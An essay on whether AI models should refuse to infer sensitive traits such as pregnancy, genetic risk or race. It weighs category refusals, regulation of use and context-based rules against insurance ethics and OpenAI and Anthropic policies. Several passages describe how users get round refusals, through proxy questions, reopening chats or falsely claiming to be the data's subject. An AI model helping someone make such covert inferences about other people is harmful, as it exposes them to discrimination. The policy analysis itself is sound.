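Target needed a statistician and a national customer database to predict which shoppers were pregnant, but now anyone can very cheaply ask a general-purpose model to try.

Supporters of refusal want models to withhold these estimates because laws restricting their use mostly bind organisations. Australia's ban covers life insurers, but not travel insurers, landlords or jealous former partners. A refusal by a widely used model would apply to all of them. It also works before any harm occurs, whereas a regulator has to find out afterwards why an insurer raised someone's premium. The insurer can give a lawful reason for the increase, and the applicant may never learn that a model was involved.

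The model would also have to refuse to make favourable inferences. Tiller warns that insurers could offer discounts to people who volunteer favourable genetic results, which would in effect penalise everyone else. In the population of 1,000, if all 900 non-carriers can prove their low risk and pay 1,000 each, only the carriers remain. The insurer can then charge them 10,000 each without ever asking for an unfavourable result. A model that confirms low risk but refuses to report high risk has the same effect.

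Australian insurers once accepted this reasoning. In 2000 the country's competition regulator approved an industry policy of not offering cheaper cover based on a genetic test, to avoid pressuring people into testing. The industry's standard still included this commitment in 2005, but the December 2016 version omitted it.

### Category rules in practice

Developers have already trained models to refuse some kinds of inference. Once OpenAI's GPT-4o could listen to speech, people could ask it about a speaker's background or character. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) divides these requests into two categories.

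OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for ungrounded inferences, which are those that "could not be determined solely from audio content", such as a speaker's race, religion, political views, occupation, intelligence, sexual preference or criminal history. It trained the model to hedge its answers when an inference could plausibly be determined from the audio, such as accent or nationality, which OpenAI calls sensitive trait attribution. The model should decline to say how intelligent a speaker is, but if a user asks about the speaker's accent, it should answer, for example, that they sound British based on the audio.

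An early version of GPT-4o behaved correctly on 60 per cent of OpenAI's test requests, and the released version on 84 per cent. The score combines requests the model should refuse with requests it should answer, so it doesn't show which kind the released version still got wrong. OpenAI reported the two separately for a related rule against identifying people by their voices. The released model refused 98 per cent of the requests it should have refused, but complied with only 83 per cent of those it should have answered, such as requests to name the source of a famous quotation.

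These scores are more than two years old, and models have changed since. In the tests by Panda and colleagues, GPT-5 declined to guess far more often than the older GPT-4.1.

The hedged answers show a limit of OpenAI's approach. "They sound British" lets the user know that the model could be wrong, but it doesn't keep the speaker's origin private. An accent is also a proxy for ethnicity, so a model that refuses to guess a speaker's race but says they sound Nigerian still reveals their likely race.

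Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) announced an explicit ban on using its products to infer characteristics such as race or religious beliefs from biometric data. Biometric data are measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as their face or voice. The ban would not cover inferring a person's religion from their writing, though the policy also forbids gathering information on people to track or target them.

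The European Union has a similar law. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned systems that use biometric data to categorise individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban has exceptions for labelling lawfully acquired datasets and for some police work. The ban doesn't cover health, so it doesn't stop a company from using a photograph to estimate whether someone is ill.

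### Where the list would end

Critics of category rules object that almost any data can predict something sensitive. Solove makes this argument against laws that give sensitive data extra protection. It also applies to AI models, because a model that refused whenever its input might reveal a protected trait would refuse nearly everything.

Supporters can avoid this by listing the answers a model will not give, instead of the data it will not read. Such a list can be fairly short. The draft Australian regulations name 14 genetic predispositions, including Lynch syndrome and Huntington disease. But even this list is not exhaustive, since information about tests for other predispositions is also protected, according to the Assistant Treasurer's statement.

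Users can also get round a list of forbidden answers. If a model won't tell an employer whether a job applicant is pregnant, the employer can ask how likely she is to take several months off next year. An insurer can ask how long someone will live. Neither question names a protected trait, but each answer depends on one. A developer can add these questions to the list, but there will always be others like them, and a determined insurer would probably find one. The list would still stop people who ask directly, which may be most of them.

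A model that refuses more categories of inference also withholds more useful answers. In the DNA Screen study, clinics saw 52 people with inherited high cholesterol, and 33 of them were not taking medication to lower it. Cholesterol readings were available for 14 people not on medication, and 13 of those people had high cholesterol. If one of the 13 had shown a model their reading and asked what could cause it, a good answer would have mentioned the inherited condition. A model that refuses every estimate of genetic risk could not give that answer. Supporters could make an exception for questions people ask about themselves, but the model's answer would then depend on who is asking as well as on the trait.

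### When the guesses get better

Another weakness of OpenAI's rule is that it depends on whether the audio can settle the answer. If models get better at detecting a trait, inferring it may no longer count as ungrounded. Gichoya and colleagues found that models can already predict race from X-rays. If a model could do the same from voices, OpenAI's definitions would seem to move questions about race from those a model refuses to those it answers with a hedge.

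A stricter reading of the definition would prevent this by counting a trait as grounded only if the audio establishes it beyond doubt. But nationality would then be ungrounded too, since many people have the accent of a country they are not citizens of. OpenAI lists nationality among the traits a model could plausibly determine, which suggests that a good guess is enough.

According to the parity argument, the more accurate an estimate is, the stronger the reason to refuse it, because it more closely resembles a test result. OpenAI instead justifies its rule on the grounds that a model may make biased or inaccurate inferences about speakers, a reason that is strongest when the model is bad at guessing.

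A developer that wants a refusal to last would therefore have to name the traits and refuse to estimate them however accurate the model is. The EU's ban works this way, since it applies to a system that categorises people by religion from their faces even if the system is usually right. But as models improve, the developer would be withholding estimates it knows are good, including from people who want them for medical reasons.

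## The case for answering and regulating the use

Others think the model should answer. They accept that an insurer or employer can misuse an estimate of someone's health, but argue that the harm comes from a decision, such as raising a premium or rejecting a job applicant. They therefore want the law to restrict those decisions and leave the estimate available to people who have a good use for it. Australia's ban on genetic discrimination already takes this approach, restricting life insurers but leaving laboratories free to run the tests.

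### Regulating harm instead of sensitive data

Much of the legal theory behind this position comes from Solove. In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), he argues that lawmakers should decide how strictly to regulate data based on the harm and risk that come from it, because they cannot judge this from the data alone.

Solove mentions researchers who used women's Facebook activity to estimate their risk of postpartum depression. A midwife could use such an estimate to offer help early, while an insurer could use it to charge the woman more for disability cover. The trait, the data and the accuracy are the same in both cases, so a rule based only on these would have to permit both uses or forbid both.

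Solove's October 2026 essay adds that consenting to data collection doesn't mean consenting to what a company infers from the data. Most privacy laws require a company to tell people what data it collects and give them some choice about it. But a shopper who lets a store record her purchases hasn't agreed to a pregnancy estimate, and the store's privacy notice can't list inferences nobody has thought of yet. Solove cites a review of 327 studies in which researchers inferred traits including health, religion and sexual orientation. He sees no easy solution. If the law treats all data that could reveal such traits as sensitive, it covers nearly all data, but if it ignores inferences, companies can easily get around it.

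Solove's argument is about privacy law, so people who want AI models to answer freely are extending it. It also supports limits on more than final decisions, because Solove wants protection to be proportionate to the harm and risk of collecting, using and transferring data. Selling a list of women who probably have postpartum depression creates a risk before any insurer sees the list, so the law could restrict the sale too.

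### What people would lose

The most obvious loss from refusing is early warning of a person's own illness. In *Genetic Information, Life Insurance, and Social Justice* (2006), O'Neill imagines a man called Bill who has a strong inherited disposition to colon cancer and dies of it at 54. If Bill had known, he could have changed his diet or had more check-ups. He might also have had children earlier or made different financial plans. Someone who would rather not know can decline the test.

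O'Neill uses the example of Bill to argue against a state ban on genetic tests, which would keep people ignorant of their own genetic risk. A model that refuses to estimate that risk for them has a similar but milder effect, because they can still go to a doctor if they suspect they need one.

Even an estimate that is usually wrong can be useful as a warning. In the earlier population of 10,000, only 20 of the 519 people whom a model flagged had the genetic variant, so an insurer that used the flag would mostly be charging the wrong people. But if a doctor uses it to decide whom to offer a genetic test, one test in 26 finds a carrier, compared with one in 400 if the doctor tests everyone. The 499 non-carriers lose some time and may worry about the result. The model would miss five carriers, so it couldn't replace other reasons for testing.

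Refusal would also affect medicine and research. Doctors might want a model to estimate heart risk from an eye scan or dementia risk from a night's sleep recording, and auditors sometimes need to estimate people's race to check whether a lender discriminates. A developer could make exceptions for these uses, but each exception would require judging the purpose of the estimate, which a category rule is meant to avoid.

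These benefits depend on how good the estimates are. When researchers tested ten models on teenagers' private messages, the models were close to useless for most of the questionnaires. A model that can't tell which teenagers feel unsupported would provide little early warning, even if its developer allowed it to answer.

### How ChatGPT guesses its users' ages

OpenAI already infers users' ages from their behaviour to protect people. In January 2026 it began rolling out a system that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system uses signals such as the age of the account, the times of day the user is active and the age they gave. The current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics a user talks about.

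Since August 2026, anyone the system classifies as under 18 has automatically received ChatGPT for Teens, a separate version of the chatbot. According to *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026), this version is not supposed to use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. It also limits content such as graphic violence and extreme dieting.

The system makes mistakes in both directions. The Decoder reported in March 2026 that it had classed about 12 per cent of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week, so at that rate it would miss about 12 million of them. OpenAI may have improved the system since then, but it did poorly in a later test described in Fowler (2026), *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*. Testers at Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns on children's use of media,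 posed as teenagers on accounts registered to adults and sent about 1,000 prompts over a week about things like puberty and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never moved them to the teen version, even after they repeatedly wrote that they were 13. One reply described what people are like "at 13", so the model had used the stated age, but the system that sorts accounts did not act on it.

This was a small test, and testers posing as teenagers may not use an account at the hours real teenagers do. Still, OpenAI had promised to default to the safer version when it was unsure of someone's age, and a week of such messages should have raised some doubt.

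TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that ChatGPT puts some adults in its teen version by mistake. They can get out by sending a selfie or an official ID to Persona, an outside company, which deletes the images within seven days and doesn't pass them to OpenAI. So they have to disclose more data to correct OpenAI's guess about their age. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* reports that OpenAI called its age checks "a privacy compromise for adults" but a worthwhile one.

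The case of OpenAI's age estimates supports judging an inference by its use. Common Sense Media wanted OpenAI to identify children much faster or require stronger age checks, and didn't object to the estimates themselves. An adult mistaken for a child loses access to some content, but can see the error in the account settings and usually fix it. The same error rate would be much harder to accept if the estimate set the price of a mortgage. Errors about age are also easy to correct with an ID, unlike errors in predicting future illness.

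OpenAI also offers to notify parents if it detects signs of acute distress in a teenager's chats. That requires an inference about mental health, which a strict category rule would forbid. But Fowler reports that testers on new accounts got no alerts, even after talking about self-harm or an eating disorder for up to an hour. The four alerts that did arrive were all on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. For now, families would lose less from a ban on such inferences than OpenAI's description of the feature suggests, but a ban would also prevent OpenAI from improving the feature.

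### The insurers' moral argument

Any rule on use has to specify which uses are wrong, and many insurers deny that pricing by risk is one of them. The Association of British Insurers' *A brave new world* argues that insurers have always tried to price as accurately as the methods of the time allowed, and it rejects the common view that sharing risk is the principle of insurance. In the 18th century, for example, the price of insuring a ship at Lloyd's depended on its destination or cargo. On this view, low-risk customers subsidise high-risk ones when insurers lack the information to tell them apart, and a better model removes that subsidy.

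When everyone in the earlier population of 1,000 pays the same premium, each non-carrier pays 900 more than their expected claims. Believers in actuarial fairness think this wrongs the non-carriers. Clifford and Iuculano, who defended HIV testing by insurers in 1987, wrote that an insurer has a responsibility to set premiums "at a level consistent with the risk represented by each individual policyholder". If they are right, a law that stops insurers from using an accurate estimate is unfair.

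Insurers also argue that they and their applicants should know the same facts, and the law has long supported them. O'Neill explains that parties to most contracts only have to avoid misrepresentation, but people buying insurance must volunteer whatever is relevant to the risk. An Australian association of life underwriters argued on this basis that insurers should be able to use any genetic test reliable enough for doctors. By the same reasoning, if applicants can ask an AI model about their risk of a heart attack, insurers should be able to ask it too.

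The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Scientific reliability and actuarial relevance* (2003) rejected the underwriters' view. A test may detect a mutation reliably without showing how much the mutation raises the chance of a claim, especially if doctors can treat the disease. The applicant and the insurer also have equal knowledge if nobody asks the model, and the market can work well without its answer.

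### Why an accurate premium may still be unjust

Suppose a carrier's premium of 10,000 exactly matches the claims the insurer should expect. That doesn't settle who should bear the cost of a gene that nobody chose. In *Insurability and the HIV Epidemic*, the philosopher Norman Daniels (1990) argues that insurers can't infer who should pay from expected claims without also assuming that people are entitled to profit from any difference between themselves and others, including a lower risk of disease.

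Few people accept that premise in general. Employers may not set pay by race or sex, even where doing so would be profitable. Daniels notes that Americans have also rejected the use of accurate predictions in insurance. In the late 1970s they came to condemn redlining, in which insurers refused to cover whole neighbourhoods, though nobody denied that a home's location helped to predict losses.

Daniels also asks how much information actuarial fairness would require insurers to use. If people have a right to premiums that match their risk, insurers seem to have a duty to look for every relevant fact, even by paying for genetic research, or at least to use all the facts already available. Daniels argues that in practice insurers use a fact when doing so is profitable. A healthy person then has a right to a discount only if some insurer can make money by measuring that kind of health, which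 is an odd principle of justice.

Cheap AI estimates make this more pressing. The cost of telling customers apart has always limited how finely insurers divide them. As that cost falls, insurers will have reason to use traits they previously ignored. During the HIV epidemic, some American insurers used a very crude form of attribute inference, trying to guess applicants' sexual orientation from their occupation and marital status to avoid insuring gay men.

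Daniels argues that health care protects people's opportunities in life, so a just society must ensure everyone can get it. This is a reason for health insurers to ignore risk, but it doesn't obviously apply to life insurance. O'Neill extends the argument to life insurance by calling it a "gateway" good. Lenders often require it for a mortgage or a large business loan, and it lets parents plan for their children's future. Charging carriers of a genetic risk more for life insurance can therefore deny them these other opportunities too.

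O'Neill then gives Bill a friend, Ben, who has lucky genes and lives to 93. If neither man knows his risk, both buy similar cover, and Ben's premiums help pay off the mortgage for Bill's family. If both men know, Ben buys much less cover, the price rises and Bill can't afford any. The old market was roughly fair, but only because people didn't know their own risks.

O'Neill sees three ways to respond:

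- Let both sides have the information, and accept that people with unlucky genes will pay more or go without cover.
- Keep everyone ignorant, including Bill.
- Let people learn their own risks in private, and replace the ordinary insurance market with compulsory cover whose price ignores risk.

O'Neill chooses the compulsory scheme, which the state could run or impose on private insurers through very tight regulation. Customers would have less choice of policy, but O'Neill thinks this matters far less than being kept ignorant or excluded. The argument supports letting a model answer Bill's questions. It is also a reason to do more than forbid insurers to use the answers, because under such a ban alone, adverse selection could undermine a voluntary market. How much damage adverse selection does in practice is disputed.

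An insurer can also price a customer's risk accurately while wrongly blaming the customer for it. The philosopher Lisa Herzog (2025), in *Will big data lift the veil of ignorance?*, imagines an insurer that studies credit card data and concludes that a customer has chosen to eat badly. The customer may live in a poor neighbourhood where no shop sells fresh food.

### How defenders reply

Landes (2015), in *How Fair Is Actuarial Fairness?*, treats insurance as cooperation and raises objections to the idea that matching premiums to risk is fair. Landes thinks the debate draws attention to how people should share the gains and burdens of cooperating. The legal scholar Travis Luis Pantin (2025), in *Premium Justice*, starts from those gains and reaches the opposite conclusion.

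In Pantin's example, Charles has a genetic disease and expects medical bills of $5,000 this year, while David expects $3,500. Both dislike uncertainty, so each would pay up to 25 per cent more than his expected bills for full cover, or $6,250 for Charles and $4,375 for David. Pantin measures each man's benefit as the most he would pay minus what he pays.

| Pricing | Charles pays | Charles's benefit | David pays | David's benefit |
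|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same price for both | $4,250 | $2,000 | $4,250 | $125 |
| Price by risk | $5,000 | $1,250 | $3,500 | $875 |

The total benefit is $2,125 either way, but pricing by risk divides it more equally. Pantin argues that neither man has a better claim to the benefit, since insurance works only if people pool their risks.

The same assumption makes a common premium harder to sustain in the population of 1,000. A non-carrier would pay at most 1,250 for cover and so would lose 650 by buying it at 1,900, which means non-carriers would stay only if the law required them to. A carrier would gain 10,600.

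Pantin's arithmetic is right, but it includes only what each man gains from the insurance contract. Charles is willing to pay more for cover because he expects to be ill, and his illness is then treated as a reason to charge him more. Pantin accepts that society may owe Charles compensation but would rather pay it through taxes. Daniels had already pointed out that if taxes cover the costs of high-risk people, low-risk people still pay for them, so much of what they save on premiums is an illusion.

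Pantin also makes a large concession on genetics. Compensating carriers of a high-risk gene through taxes would require the government to find them and work out what each is owed. If insurers must ignore the gene, the subsidy to carriers automatically adjusts to the extra cost of covering them. Pantin accepts that this may justify targeted bans where the disadvantage is severe and nobody chose it. Pantin also accepts that some classifications, such as race, may be too demeaning to allow even if they are accurate.

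In *Reasonable restrictions on underwriting*, the philosopher Joseph Heath rejects the main arguments that risk-based premiums are unjust. He also faults the usual defences of these premiums because they would give insurers more freedom than most other businesses have. He accepts pricing by risk as the normal rule, with exceptions where they protect important social goods.

Daniels and Heath disagree about who has to justify themselves, but both leave room for laws that forbid insurers from using a particular trait. Actuarial fairness is therefore a weak objection to regulating use. It does mean lawmakers need a reason for each ban, and a reason that is good enough for life insurance may not be good enough for holiday or yacht insurance.

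### Whether anyone can check

A rule on use does little if nobody can tell when an insurer breaks it. In 2003 Australian law allowed insurers to discriminate only based on reasonable statistical evidence or, where there was none, other reasonable grounds. But the Australian Law Reform Commission found that insurers decided which genetic tests met that standard. Unless a customer complained or went to court, no independent body checked their decisions. The New South Wales Anti-Discrimination Board called this an onerous burden on individuals.

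The Commission recommended that an independent body assess particular genetic tests, and that industry codes require insurers to follow its recommendations. Assessing tests individually was realistic at the time. In the two years to November 2002, Australian life insurers received only 235 applications with genetic test results, and more than 200 of them involved just five conditions. An AI model can estimate the same risks from so many combinations of data that no committee could assess each inference. In *Algorithms and AI Are Radically Changing Insurance. Regulators Are Behind the Curve*, the insurance law scholar Rick Swedloff warns that the growing use of AI to set prices could erode basic legal protections.

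Regulators could inspect an insurer's whole pricing system instead. They could require the insurer to disclose what data go in, and submit invented applications that differ in one detail to see whether the price changes. These checks would catch some violations that no customer would notice. They would take money and expertise, and an insurer could still hide an estimate that an underwriter made informally with a chatbot. The underwriter might be stopped if the chatbot refused, but an insurer that builds its own model would not be.

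Some effects of inference don't depend on insurers' decisions. Torben Iversen and Philipp Rehm, political scientists whom Herzog discusses, predict that people who learn they are at low risk will become less willing to pay for public insurance. They may be too pessimistic, since the United States expanded health coverage through the Affordable Care Act even as data improved. But if they are right, accurate answers could weaken support for the compulsory schemes that O'Neill favours, and no limit on insurers would prevent that.

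Regulating use is even harder when the user is a private individual. If a father asks a model whether his daughter is pregnant, he makes no decision that an insurance or employment regulator could review, and his reaction to the answer may harm her that same evening.

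## The case for deciding by who asks, about whom and why

People who want models to decide by context think a model should consider who is asking, whom the estimate is about and what it is for. A model could then refuse to tell the father whether his daughter is pregnant but still answer the daughter if she asked about herself. A rule based only on the trait would treat the two requests alike.

### Contextual integrity

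This position draws on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in the article *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and the book *Privacy in Context* (2010). Nissenbaum argues that each setting has norms for how information shared there may be passed on. Patients expect their doctor to describe their symptoms to a specialist, but not to their employer. A flow of information that breaks those norms violates privacy, even if the information was never secret. Everyone in a queue can see what a shopper buys, but she would have good reason to object if one of them wrote down her purchases and sent the list to her employer.

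Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the terms of transmission, such as consent or confidentiality. The Target case shows how these parameters apply to an inference.

| Parameter | A shopper buys lotion | Target estimates that she is pregnant | She asks a chatbot whether her purchases suggest pregnancy |
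|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The shopper | Target's statistician | The chatbot |
| Recipient | The shop | Target's marketers | The shopper |
| Subject | The shopper | The shopper | The shopper |
| Type of information | Purchases | Pregnancy | Pregnancy |
| Terms of transmission | She hands it over to complete a sale | She doesn't know, and Target wants to sell her more | She asked for it |

Target's estimate concerns the same person as the original sale, and everything else about it is different. The chatbot estimates the same trait from the same purchases, but the shopper both requests and receives the estimate.

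Inference makes the theory harder to apply, because the shopper never told anyone that she was pregnant. Target may treat its estimate much like a receipt if the norms of shopping apply, but under the norms of health information it should not have obtained the estimate. The norms of health information make more sense, because what an employer or a father could do to her depends on what they learn rather than on the data behind it.

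People also disagree about what the norms are. An insurer could argue that inferring an illness only recovers information applicants already have a duty to disclose. Critics could object that applicants don't know about the inference, but the insurer could respond by telling them about the analysis and requiring them to agree to it.

Nissenbaum treats established norms as a starting point that people can challenge by asking whether a flow of information serves the values and purposes of its setting. But believers in actuarial fairness and their critics disagree about the purpose of life insurance. Someone who thinks insurance exists to price risk accurately will find the insurer's inference appropriate, and contextual integrity alone gives them no reason to change their mind.

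### How far developers' rules depend on context

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the public rulebook for how its models should behave, forbids models from answering requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if the information is available online (OpenAI, 2025). Whether information counts as private "depends in part on context". If a user in Toronto asks how to reach the mayor, for example, the model should give the office phone number but not the mayor's personal one. The rule has the highest level of authority in the Model Spec, so neither users nor businesses that build on the model can switch it off.

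The examples under this rule involve contact details and identity numbers, which a model would look up, not infer. OpenAI's rule on material that users supply comes closer to inference. It allows a model to translate, summarise or classify such material even if it contains sensitive information. Under these rules, a model should refuse to compile a list of a company's employees with their home addresses, but if a user uploads an alumni directory, it should put the names and phone numbers into a spreadsheet. OpenAI reasons that someone who already has the material gains little from a new version of it.

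That reason doesn't apply to attribute inference. An insurer that uploads its applicants' shopping records already has the purchases, but it doesn't have a list of the applicants who are probably diabetic. OpenAI also tells the model not to add new disallowed content, so a strict reading of its rules would forbid the list even if the insurer called the task classification. A looser reading would allow it, because classifying is a permitted task.

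The newest version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from 29 October 2026, uses Nissenbaum's term. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that it asks for "contextual integrity" when a model draws on earlier conversations, stored memories or files. In OpenAI's example, a woman who has told the model that she is pregnant later asks it to draft a message to her colleagues, and the draft must not reveal the pregnancy. The model should also keep track of what a user told it and what it inferred, and it should not use information just because it is available.

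This example is easy, since hardly anyone would want the model to announce the pregnancy. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. In a harder case, a manager asks the company's assistant why this employee has started turning down business trips. The assistant may be able to work out the reason from her messages, and the manager has a legitimate interest in staffing the trips.

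Mowshowitz also summarises OpenAI as advising models to work context into an answer silently or naturally where possible. If the model has guessed that a user is pregnant and leaves wine out of a dinner plan without saying why, it acts on an unspoken inference, much as Target did with its coupon booklets. But the user can ask the model how it used context, and according to KIberblick, it should answer fully and accurately.

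These are goals, and OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

Anthropic's rules for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision, combine both approaches. *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* forbids customers to have an agent analyse personal information to build profiles based on people's "protected attributes, sensitive characteristics, or personal circumstances". It makes no exceptions based on who wants the profile. Read literally, the rule would stop a clinic from having an agent list patients who may be developing diabetes. But it appears under a heading about surveillance and unauthorised data collection, so Anthropic probably didn't have clinics in mind. A neighbouring rule depends on context, forbidding tracking of people's activities or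 movements only if they have not been notified or given consent.

### Eight requests

The table shows how the three positions differ on the same requests. "Refuse by type" means a strict rule against estimating any individual's health, ethnicity or similar traits from indirect data.

| Request | Refuse by type | Answer and regulate the use | Decide by context |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user sends their own photograph and asks whether they look ill | Refuse | Answer | Answer, and say how uncertain the estimate is |
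| A parent asks whether a 15-year-old's messages suggest depression | Refuse | Answer | Explain warning signs and how to help, but don't give a diagnosis |
| Someone asks whether a date's photographs suggest a mental illness | Refuse | Answer | Refuse |
| A clinician asks for a patient's heart risk from an eye scan | Refuse | Answer | Answer |
| A life insurer uploads shopping records and asks which applicants are likely to be diabetic | Refuse | Answer, but the law may forbid using the estimate to set premiums | Refuse |
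| An employer asks which staff are likely to be pregnant | Refuse | Answer, but the law forbids acting on it | Refuse |
| An epidemiologist asks how common diabetes is likely to be in each district, based on grouped pharmacy sales | Answer, since the estimate is not about an individual | Answer | Answer, if the groups are large |
| A regulator asks for the likely ethnicity of loan applicants, to test a lender for bias | Refuse | Answer | Answer, if the estimates stay within the audit |

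A supporter of deciding by context would say that refusing whole categories of inference withholds useful answers from the user, the clinician and the regulator, while answering freely gives the prospective partner, the insurer and the employer information they should not have. Regulating how inferences are used works least well for the prospective partner, since no law governs why people turn each other down.

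Deciding by context also helps with questions that don't name a trait, such as which staff are likely to take several months off next year. A model that considers context can detect that an employer wants a prediction about a named woman's body or family, however the question is worded.

The parent's request is the hardest of the eight. Parents are responsible for their children's health, so a parent who asks about a toddler's rash should get a direct answer. But a 15-year-old has some claim to privacy, and the parent may be part of the reason the teenager is unhappy. The type of trait matters too, because a parent who learns of a suicide risk can get help, but may throw a child out on learning that the child is probably gay. Telling parents about acute danger, as OpenAI says it does for teenagers' accounts, reveals much less than a full report on the teenager's state of mind.

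Even a question about oneself can have more than one subject. Suppose someone whose grandmother had Huntington disease asks a model to estimate whether they carry the variant. If they do, the parent on that side of the family almost certainly carries it too, and that parent may have chosen not to find out. Most people would still let the grandchild ask, but the answer also concerns the parent, however the five parameters are set.

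The epidemiologist's request is easier to check than most because the data are visibly grouped. But a user can sometimes recover an individual estimate from group totals. If a model estimates 6.30 cases of diabetes among 50 customers, and 5.95 after the user removes one of them, the difference implies a 35 per cent risk for that customer. To prevent this, a model would have to link the two questions, which is difficult if they arrive in separate conversations.

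### When the model can't tell who is asking

A model may be unable to tell whether a photograph shows the user or the user's date. A user who is refused can open a new conversation and claim to be the person in the picture. An insurer can claim to be a hospital, and an employer can claim to be doing research. OpenAI acknowledges in the 2025 Model Spec that a model often lacks the context to judge whether a user is misusing someone's data, and instructs it to assume that users have the right to share what they upload.

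OpenAI is much less trusting about political persuasion. In one of its examples, a 41-year-old man with two daughters says how he plans to vote and asks the model to change his mind. OpenAI says the model should offer general arguments without tailoring them to him, because otherwise anyone could get round the rule by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate. The same reasoning applies to attribute inference, since a jealous partner can paste in someone else's messages and call them "mine". If the risk of lying were enough to rule out an answer, a model would have to refuse even people who ask about themselves, and deciding by context would have the same result as refusing by type.

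A rule can be worth having even if some people lie to get around it. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for a health estimate, 700 about themselves and 300 about someone else. If the model answers only people who say they are asking about themselves, and 100 of the 300 come back and lie, the other 200 still don't get an estimate.

| Rule | Estimates given to people about themselves | Estimates given about someone else |
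|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 |
| Answer everyone | 700 | 300 |
| Answer people who say they are asking about themselves | 700 | 100 |

In this invented case, the rule prevents 200 estimates about other people without disadvantaging honest users. Refusing everyone would be better only if an estimate about someone else does, on average, more than seven times as much harm as an estimate about oneself does good. That seems unlikely for most skin conditions, but for sexual orientation in a country that imprisons gay people, the harm may be far more than seven times the good. The rule prevents no estimates about other people if all 300 people lie.

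Anthropic recommends this kind of reasoning in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which describes the values it wants the model to have. Because Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to, Anthropic suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message and choose the response that would be best across the whole group. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on rules of action. Anthropic's approach can handle requests that nobody foresaw, but outsiders will find it harder to predict which of the eight requests Claude would answer.

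A model could also ask people why they want an estimate. OpenAI's rule on illegal activity forbids its model to ask people's reasons when deciding whether to comply, although the model should refuse people who volunteer a harmful purpose. If a model handled inference the same way, it would refuse an employer who said they wanted to avoid the cost of maternity leave, but might answer one who kept that motive quiet. If the model asked, the second employer would have to lie to get an answer, and a false statement on record could matter later in court.

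### Defaults, credentials and contracts

Developers could reduce the problem by setting different defaults for estimates about the user and estimates about other people. The source of the data can help a model tell the two apart. Months of conversation from one account are probably about the account's owner, while a file of 4,000 shoppers is mostly about other people. A developer could let the model draw on a user's own conversations when the user asks about their health, but have it withhold estimates about named people in uploaded files unless something in the setting justified them.

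Developers already vary a model's behaviour according to the user. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. But to apply them, OpenAI has to work out which users are in that age range, and it does so with an error-prone age-prediction system. A model that decides by who is asking therefore needs to know more about its users and has to infer what they don't tell it, so a rule meant to limit attribute inference may end up requiring more of it.

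Credentials reduce this guessing. A hospital could give its doctors accounts through which a model will estimate heart risk from an eye scan, and a regulator could do the same for its auditors. But a credential proves someone's profession, not their purpose. A doctor can look up a former partner, and some doctors examine applicants for life insurers. The hospital could limit each doctor to their own patients and log every request, as it may already do for medical files. Credentials would still not help people without a recognised profession, such as a woman who looks after her father with dementia and wants to know whether his recent emails show that he is getting worse.

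A business that builds a model into its product usually has far more information about its users than the model does. OpenAI lets such businesses give the model instructions that outrank the users' own, so a hospital could tell it that everyone on the system is a clinician. The hospital couldn't waive the privacy rule, but it could supply the context that determines whether a patient's heart risk counts as private in that conversation.

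An insurer could write the same instruction. An AI developer would therefore need to require business customers to state what they will use the model for and let auditors check, and it would need to cut off any that lied. This would regulate use, with the AI developer as the regulator. A developer knows which insurers have bought access to its model, which an insurance regulator might take years to discover. But the developer also earns money from those insurers, so it has a reason not to look closely at what they ask.

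## Whether an inference wrongs someone before anyone acts on it

Most of the objections to attribute inference so far concern what someone does with an estimate, as when an insurer raises a premium or a father confronts his daughter. Some philosophers think that working out a private fact about a person can wrong them even if nobody acts on it. If they are right, a model that refuses to make the inference might prevent a wrong that laws restricting only the use of estimates would allow.

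In 2014 Samaritans, a charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline in the UK and Ireland, launched an app called Radar. For Twitter users who signed up, Radar scanned the public tweets of everyone they followed and alerted them when someone seemed distressed or suicidal. Samaritans did not tell the people whose tweets it scanned or ask for their consent. It explained that all the tweets were public, "so user privacy is not an issue". Within days, critics had started a petition accusing it of breaching people's privacy, and nine days after the launch Samaritans took Radar offline permanently.

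Samaritans hoped its Radar app would save lives, and the app used only tweets that anyone could read. If Radar still wronged people, it must have done so by inferring their state of mind or by telling their followers about it. Radar did both, so the case doesn't show whether the inference would be wrong if no one were told.

### The argument that inferring can infringe privacy

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1975 that people who make something public give up their right to privacy over it, even if they do so by accident. Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, take this view to cover anything others can infer from what a person makes public, and they reject it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

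1. A person who keeps a fact private has a right to privacy over it until she waives that right.
2. People can waive a right only intentionally.
3. Someone who publishes one fact without realising that it reveals another does not intend to publish the second.
4. She therefore keeps her right over the second fact, and anyone who sets out to infer it infringes that right.

In Rumbold and Wilson's main example, an actress called Annabel keeps her rare genetic disorder secret. She posts her DNA online to promote medical research, unaware that a specialist could detect the disorder in it. A researcher called Brian does so and tells the newspapers. Annabel was careless, but Rumbold and Wilson compare her to someone who leaves the keys in a car, which doesn't entitle anyone else to drive it away.

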